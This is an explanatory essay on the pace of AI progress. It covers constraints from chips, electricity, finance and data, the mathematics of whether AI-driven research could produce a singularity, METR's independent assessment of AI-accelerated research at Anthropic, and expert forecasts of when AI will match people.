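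There is good evidence that the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is wide, but less evidence that it is growing. At METR's trend of a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would have lengthened 3.9-fold between March and October. The estimates from OpenAI's success rates rose 2.6-fold at 50% success and 1.3-fold at 80%. If researchers had kept delegating the same kinds of task, the gap would have grown by about half at 50% success and roughly tripled at 80%. There is no comparable scale for research judgment, only METR's finding that designs once clearly below its bar are now about level with it.

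## Could shortages of computing power, data or money slow growth?

Developers need more and more computing power to keep AI improving at a steady pace. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed as much power as 250,000 households. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their cost and power needs had doubled every year. Cost and power needs can't keep doubling every year forever, so growth could slow even if the training methods keep working.

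### Why steady gains need exponential inputs

A *scaling law* describes how a model's performance improves as developers use more resources to train it. In pretraining, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage, so two such cuts take a hundred times the original computing power. According to Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computing power to pretrain as the one before.

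Better methods help too. A method that gets the same result with a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the computing power. *Effective compute* is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did far better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science tests, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to a new method rather than to much more training computation.

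If computing power grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 3.6 doublings. If computing power only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. If each doubling brings the same gain, progress is 28% slower in the second case. The last column below applies this calculation to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), starting from its recent pace of 14 points a year.

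| Computing power | Methods | Effective compute | Doublings a year | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | 3.6 | 14 |
| ×2 | ×3 | ×6 | 2.6 | 10 |
| ×2 | ×2 | ×4 | 2.0 | 8 |
| No growth | ×3 | ×3 | 1.6 | 6 |

The third row covers the possibility that scarce computing power also slows the search for better methods. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and Epoch AI has estimated that experiments use about a third of AI's electricity.

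### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. It also estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
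|---|---|
| Electricity (many sites in the United States) | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within the computation | 150,000 to 5 million |

The last constraint exists because a model's layers must run one after another, which causes a delay that adding chips can't remove. The study projected that electricity would run short first, then chips. It did not predict whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

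Little is known about the largest training runs since early 2025, so outsiders can't yet test the main forecast, though they can check whether the supply of each input has kept up.

### Chips

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

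By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold. At that slower rate, the total would reach about 900 million by the end of 2029. The 2024 forecast assumed that the equivalent of 100 million H100s would be available for training in 2030, so chip supply is roughly on course if a developer can use a ninth of the total for one training run.

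The forecast was also right about what would hold back chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory rose from 52% of an AI chip's component costs in early 2024 to 63%. Manufacturers are expanding. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers still wanted more.

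The leading AI companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15–20% of the world total at the end of 2025, so they could increase their share. Starting from 20%, they would reach about 80% within five years if those rates continued, or in a little over three years if the world total grew 2.6-fold a year instead.

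After that, the two companies could not grow much faster than the chip industry. In the example above, if growth in computing power fell from fourfold to 2.6-fold, progress would slow by 17%.

Training also competes with paying customers for chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand, measured in tokens, was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it combines tokens from small, cheap models with tokens from large ones. Prices also point to a shortage. The cost of renting AI chips normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that it rose by 30% in four months in 2026.

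Newer chips have eased the pressure on computing capacity somewhat. Epoch estimated in November that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because there were more chips and they were better at this work. That is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

### Electricity and sites

The 2024 study based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A training run on the scale forecast for 2030 would take 5,000 times as much computation. In the study's forecast, more efficient chips cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2, and longer training runs by a factor of 3. Together these savings come to a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

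The study projected that single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. The largest operating site, xAI's Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts for its computers in September 2026, according to Epoch's ranking of data centres. OpenAI's total capacity across all its sites rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027.

Total power use has probably also grown faster than forecast. The study's central estimate implied that American AI data centres would use about 8 gigawatts by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide by July. If half of that was in the United States, American use had already passed 10 gigawatts.

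A lack of electricity has not stopped growth so far, but finding enough buildings with a power connection has been difficult. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that chips might sit unused because he didn't have "warm shells to plug into", meaning finished buildings with power. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?* includes this quotation and a similar complaint from the head of Google's parent company about power, land and supply chains.

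Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, is expected to take four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Long lead times slow growth because companies must commit money years before they know whether the previous generation of models has paid off. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

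Developers can partly avoid this problem by spreading a training run across several sites. They can also pay for new gas or solar plants, which would take three to five years, according to the 2024 study. By the study's estimate, the power infrastructure for a large run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity too.

### Money

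The largest cloud companies spent $156 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch also expected this spending to exceed the companies' cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing and savings.

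The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and promised purchases.

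In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's deals are an example of circular financing. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease, and Broadcom, which sells such chips, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. A fall in demand for AI would therefore reduce Broadcom's sales and make it more likely to have to pay out on its guarantee.

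The same deals show how much investors are still willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) counts nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The essay concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit.

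AI companies depend on continued revenue growth to pay for the computing power to train better models, which then bring in more revenue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). But Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is a short time, but a long pause would make its building plans much harder to finance.

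Revenue growth also has an upper limit. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye. They present this as a reason growth must slow by then unless AI transforms the economy, not as a forecast.

### Human-written data and scored tasks

Larger models need more data as well as more computing power. The 2024 study estimated that 50 times as much data supports about 3,300 times as much training computation, so computation grows slightly faster than the square of the data. For computation to grow fourfold each year, the data would have to roughly double each year. The study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text and projected that this amount would grow by only 50% by 2030.

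Images, video and audio might triple the usable data, and developers can train on the same text more than once. The study's estimate of the data limit covers a wide range because nobody knows how useful this extra material would be. At the low end, data would limit training to 3,000 times GPT-4's computation, below the 10,000 times that the study described as likely. Text written by models could help, but only if their mistakes are filtered out.

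Reinforcement learning needs less human-written text but more tasks that can be scored reliably. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned in May 2025 that developers might struggle to find or create enough varied, difficult problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training could use up to about 333,000 different questions (10,400 updates with 32 questions each). A run with 1,000 times as many attempts could use up to 333 million. Reusing a much smaller set would help only until the model solved every question in it every time.

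Developers can also spend the extra computation on longer tasks. If each task is 100 times as long, the same 1,000-fold increase in computation requires only ten times as many tasks. But long tasks are harder to write and to score reliably. Models can generate their own problems when a program can check the answers, so developers are most likely to run short of tasks for work that needs human judgment.

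### Was the faster pace since 2024 a one-off?

Some researchers argue that the faster pace since 2024 was temporary, because developers could expand reinforcement learning cheaply only while it was a small part of their spending. OpenAI's o3, for example, came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Epoch calculated in May 2025 that, at that pace, reinforcement learning might within a year need as much computation as the largest training runs. It could then grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year.

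The table shows the calculation for a model whose pretraining costs 100 units.

| Reinforcement learning | Total cost | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above, and Ord reads OpenAI's results as suggesting that each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. The early increases add little to the total cost, but the last makes the whole model 5.5 times as expensive. In October 2025, Ord estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much as the whole training run. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic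 were not far behind.

If this growth had been the main cause of the faster pace, progress should have slowed sharply in 2026. A tenfold increase every four months is about ten doublings a year, while fourfold annual growth is two. Yet in November METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, and the best ECI score was about five months ahead of its trend.

Progress in 2026 may also have had a one-off boost. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in spring 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months on the company's own version of the ECI, though outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's version. It also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Todd therefore thinks an unusually large increase in training computation is one of the most likely explanations. Such an increase brings future progress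 forward, so a slower period should follow, but any slowdown had ended by November.

Progress didn't slow, perhaps partly because reinforcement learning became more efficient. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI cites an experiment in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with added computation under an improved method as under GRPO. Developers have also applied reinforcement learning to more kinds of work, where the first gains may still take little computation. Running models is also getting cheaper. The cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath fell by roughly two-thirds between April and December 2025.

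The results of 2026 therefore count against the prediction of an early, sharp slowdown, but they don't refute the arithmetic behind it. Companies don't publish reinforcement learning's share of their computing budgets, so some of the cheap growth may have lasted longer than Ord expected. Better pretraining or AI's help with research may also have compensated when it ended.

### Which limit could come first?

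Chips and data centers with power are already scarce. Higher rental prices for computing power suggest that developers would use more if they could get it. More factories for memory and chip packaging would help, as would ways to run models with less computing power, which would free chips for training. New power plants take longer to build, so companies have to order them years ahead.

Money is more likely to become the main limit towards the end of the decade. Epoch estimates that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world economy. Companies could pay for that only if their revenue grew very rapidly.

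Finance could also become a limit sooner, because investors can change their minds in weeks. The Bank of England reports that their expectations of AI companies' earnings have swung repeatedly since July. Epoch AI expects growth to continue until 2030, but its report *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not, along with strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

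If spending stopped growing, progress would not stop straight away. Suppose companies spent the same amount on chips every year and each dollar bought 30% more computing power than the year before. If no chips were retired, the world's total computing power would still grow by about 80% in the first year, 58% in the second and 48% in the third. If methods kept improving threefold a year, progress would be 32% slower than in the original example in the first year and 40% slower in the third.

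## Could AI that improves AI cause a singularity?

If chips, power and money run short, progress will depend more on better methods, which AI already helps find. A better method makes a better model, which can help find the next method. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. In economists' models of research, the answer depends on the size of a single number.

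### The condition for runaway growth

Let S be software quality, meaning the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. Each time the total effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. At r = 1, doubling the effort doubles the quality, while at r = 0.5, doubling the quality takes four times the effort.

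Now let AI do all the research, on chips whose number never changes. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research a day, so the effort accumulates at a speed of

dR/dt = S

S doubles when total research effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a total 2^(1/r) times as high, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. The AI researchers now work twice as fast, so this doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the previous one.

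At r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the one before and takes 19% longer. At r = 1.2 it needs only 1.78 times as much and takes 11% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the totals are:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 7.3 years | 25 years | 164 years |
| 1.0 | Same | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
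| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only about nine times as long as the first, so software quality becomes infinite after about nine years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. At r = 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, growth continues forever but keeps slowing down. No real program can improve without limit, so r would have to fall eventually, perhaps after a very large gain.

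Growth can still be fast when r is below 1 if companies keep adding chips. In the long run, software then doubles r / (1 − r) times for every doubling of the chips. At r = 0.8 that is four times, so if the number of chips doubled every year, software would improve 16-fold a year. This would be far faster than today's progress but still ordinary exponential growth.

### Estimates of r

The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers publish the gain in playing strength from each update. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, but the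 estimate is only 1.1 standard errors below the critical value of 1.

Epoch also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Its middle estimate of r was above 1 in all four, though never by a statistically significant margin. Each estimate relied on a single average rate of progress and measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Epoch found an r of only about 0.25 for the whole American economy. So returns to software research look unusually high, but Epoch did not consider this strong evidence that software alone could cause a singularity.

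Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought used the same condition in 2025 and also thought r might exceed 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates also fall on both sides of 1, and according to the essay, the data on research effort and its results are very imperfect.

The value of r depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Suppose effort is measured by the number of researchers, which grows 1.6-fold a year, while AI methods improve threefold. When both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates, ln 3 / ln 1.6, or about 2.3, which would mean a very rapid explosion.

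But suppose the computing power for experiments also grew fourfold a year, and that it contributes 40% of research input while people contribute 60%. Total input then grew 2.3-fold a year, which lowers r to 1.3. AI researchers would multiply only the human part, so the number to compare with 1 is 60% of 1.3, or 0.79. The same past progress now implies that growth would slow down. If methods had improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the result would be 1.7, and growth would again keep accelerating. Researchers don't know any of these numbers well enough to tell whether the result is above or below 1.

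### When part of the work stays slow

The equation also assumes that AI does all of the research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 70 hours of the work ten times as fast. Those 70 hours shrink to 7, so the project takes 37 hours and is only 2.7 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 30 hours would remain, and the project would be 3.3 times as fast.

This argument, often used against an explosion, also implies that the largest gains could come late. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the whole process runs 5.3 times as fast, and at 99% it runs 9.2 times as fast. Once AI does its share almost instantly, raising that share from 90% to 99% increases the possible speed-up from 10-fold to 100-fold. A long period of modest gains could therefore end in a sudden acceleration.

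The share of the work that humans still do is hard to shrink if it consists of tasks that no machine can score, such as choosing which experiments deserve a month of computing time. If AI improves at these tasks only gradually, they will keep the whole process close to human speed for some time.

### The dispute over computing power

Experiments could stay slow even if AI speeds up the rest of AI research. An AI system might come up with ideas a hundred times as fast as a person, but it would still have to train models to find out which ideas work. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether slow experiments would stop an intelligence explosion that relied on software alone.

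At one extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods depend only on the computing power available for experiments. The paper describes this assumption as plausible and uses it partly because it keeps the model simple. If it were true, adding unlimited AI researchers without adding chips would produce no extra progress. The equation S = R^r assumes the opposite, that thinking alone produces progress.

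Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. At 1 or above, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, a fixed number of chips caps the speed of research, however many researchers there are. Some participants in the dispute cited estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for labour and capital in the American economy.

Elasticities in this range limit how much extra labour can speed up research, but the limit can be very high. If computing power contributes 40% of research input, an elasticity of 0.45 means that unlimited labour could make research at most 2.1 times as fast, which would barely be noticeable next to today's progress. At an elasticity of 0.87, the limit is about 460 times, which would allow a dramatic explosion before the shortage of chips ended it. There is also little reason to expect AI research to resemble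 factories and shops in this respect.

The history of software gives sceptics some support. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster chips let people try more complicated ideas. If so, software progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing.

The best reply is that labour can use better judgment to get more out of each experiment, as well as run more of them. The number of experiments the chips can run soon limits the gains from faster coding, but better judgment can still help. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal results, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing time than the experts, which suggests that AI can already help in this way, at least on problems with a clear measure of success.

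Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, since a small model may do what once took a large one. But a method that works in small models can fail in large ones, and testing it at full scale will always use a large share of a company's chips. This would weaken the feedback loop even if r were well above 1. If AI researchers did all the labour, r was 0.8 and experiments contributed 40% of research input, doubling the number of chips every year would improve software 2.9-fold a year. If experiments weren't needed, software would improve 16-fold a year.

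A company could test this by giving some of its research teams twice as many chips and others twice as much help from AI, then comparing their results after a few months. No company has published such an experiment.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

The limited evidence comes from programmers, research companies and one outside investigation. Programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR let experienced developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers thought it was making them faster.

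METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers from the first trial, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the 47 new developers, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

AI probably helped more than these figures suggest. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part for the same reason, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took. METR concluded that the trial gave only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, and began looking for other ways to measure it.

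Speedups can also overstate the gain in value. If AI turns a two-day job into a ten-minute one, people may start doing jobs that were never worth two days. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more valuable their work had become.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

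Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the extra code raises researchers' productivity, though some colleagues disagree with the result. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, and to about 2 if AI also writes almost twice as many lines for the same job.

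The figure is also relevant to the argument about bottlenecks. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their useful code, because the other half of their work would limit them. Kwa thinks an eightfold increase therefore rules out such a strict bottleneck. That holds only if most of the extra code was worth writing. Kwa's own examples from METR include a diagram of a project's dependencies and an elaborate redo of its statistics for a single sanity check.

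Making researchers more productive speeds up a company's research by a smaller factor, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With the same chips, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make the company's research 1.8 times as fast.

OpenAI publishes similar counts. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. But the researchers would not necessarily have done that work themselves without the agents. The agents are also expensive. In November Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

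In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were also writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these counts. In November OpenAI added its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to these measures. The index is the most useful of them because it tracks how good the models are, whereas a team can run twice as many experiments without learning anything more.

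### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic. Its version of the index, the AECI, covers models the company has never released. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's benchmark scores, computing budgets, staffing data and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work.

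METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. METR's analysis may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case the speed-up is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure may be misleading.

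According to METR, faster growth in training computation can't explain the speed-up. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though they thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has added about 70% to the old pace. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times, the same share gives about 30%.

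Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

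The conclusion still has some value despite the redactions, because METR saw the evidence and kept control of its own findings. But METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether they would have chosen the same one. The published estimate of 1.9 also depends on an index that mostly covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models are getting better at choosing research directions twice as fast as before.

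### A single jump or a faster trend?

Critics of METR's estimate think one unusually good model might account for much of it. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend. One such jump makes a year's progress look faster even if the models before and after it improve at the old rate. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers, not to help from AI. Todd pointed out that the result could also be a fluke, since a single model should barely change the estimate of a trend.

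The unreleased models make it harder to explain everything this way. Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump, with no change in pace afterwards, could explain the results from the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

There could also have been both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a member of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that a large jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. On this reading, the jump accounts for part of the acceleration, but a substantial amount remains. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger.

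The most defensible conclusion is that Anthropic's progress is now between about 1.33 and 2 times as fast as before, and that AI probably contributed a good part of this speed-up. Even the lower end would have surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

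Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast if computing power grows no faster than before. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods, research labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers would also use up the easiest ideas sooner, and the next ones take more work, so after several months the required speedup might be about ten times.

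In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff similarly estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's first developer trial gives a good reason for that caution.

Others get very different answers from the same kind of reasoning. Under Greenblatt's formula, the pace of AI progress would double if researchers were 3.5 times as productive. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that its staff were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. For the 12-fold speed-up in the polls, Greenblatt's formula implies that a company would move 3.9 times as fast, while Anthropic's estimate implies about 1.6 times. The productivity of individual researchers is therefore a poor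 guide to the speed of AI progress until someone finds out how the two are related.

### Anthropic's threshold

Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research.

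Anthropic's public statements became stronger over a few months. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

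Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement therefore shows that Anthropic takes the prospect seriously, but it adds no measurement to METR's.

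### Why a doubled pace is not yet a singularity

A singularity would require progress to keep speeding itself up. If a model's score used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28, the trend is steeper but still a straight line. AI progress has sped up before without this kind of feedback loop, when developers introduced reasoning models in 2024.

The effect of a one-time boost to research can fade. Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as fast, then never gets better at helping. The numbers of staff and chips keep growing at the rates that used to improve methods threefold a year. If r is 0.8 and experiments contribute 40% of research input, methods improve at almost 1.9 times the old pace in the first year. In the second year, the pace falls to about 1.1 times the old one, because the easy discoveries have already been made. The company ends up only about a year ahead of where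 it would have been without the boost.

The first year of that example looks much like what METR found at Anthropic. As Cotra points out, AI has to keep becoming more helpful to sustain a doubled pace. To accelerate progress further, its helpfulness has to grow even faster. This could well happen, since Anthropic's models are still improving quickly and each one helps to build the next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so it is hard to tell whether METR had good evidence against bottlenecks or simply saw no sign of them yet.

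Comparing the pace of progress across successive generations of models would give better evidence. If AI's help is compounding, progress should speed up again with each generation, by more than additional staff and chips can explain. If AI gave a one-time boost, the pace should start to fall back within a year or two. METR's data cover about a year of faster progress, which is too short to show which is happening.

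## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters use trend lines, models and their own judgment to fill the gaps in this evidence. Their dates for AI catching up with people range from 2027 to 2040, partly because they are predicting different events.

### When could AI match people?

The table lists forecasts made in 2026. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event even odds.

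| Forecaster | Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AI can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 | Judgment |
| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Judgment |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | Median around early 2028 | Several extrapolated trends |
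| Ajeya Cotra | An AI company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 | Median early 2030 | Judgment |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Nearly the same as Cotra's | Median early 2031 | Judgment |
| Thomas Kwa | AI does 99% of the work in AI research | Median 2032 | Model with eight inputs |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgment |

Legg and Hassabis, both founders of Google DeepMind, set different standards for AGI. Legg's "Minimal AGI" has to match an ordinary person, and Digg reported in November that the 65% was provisional. Hassabis gave the later date to *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), and it was earlier than his previous forecast. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, mentions Hassabis's proposed "Einstein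 Test". To pass, a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, which very few people could do.

Cotra's and Greenblatt's medians both come from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). AI could reach their milestone, which they call parity, while people are still useful enough that dismissing them would slow the company down somewhat.

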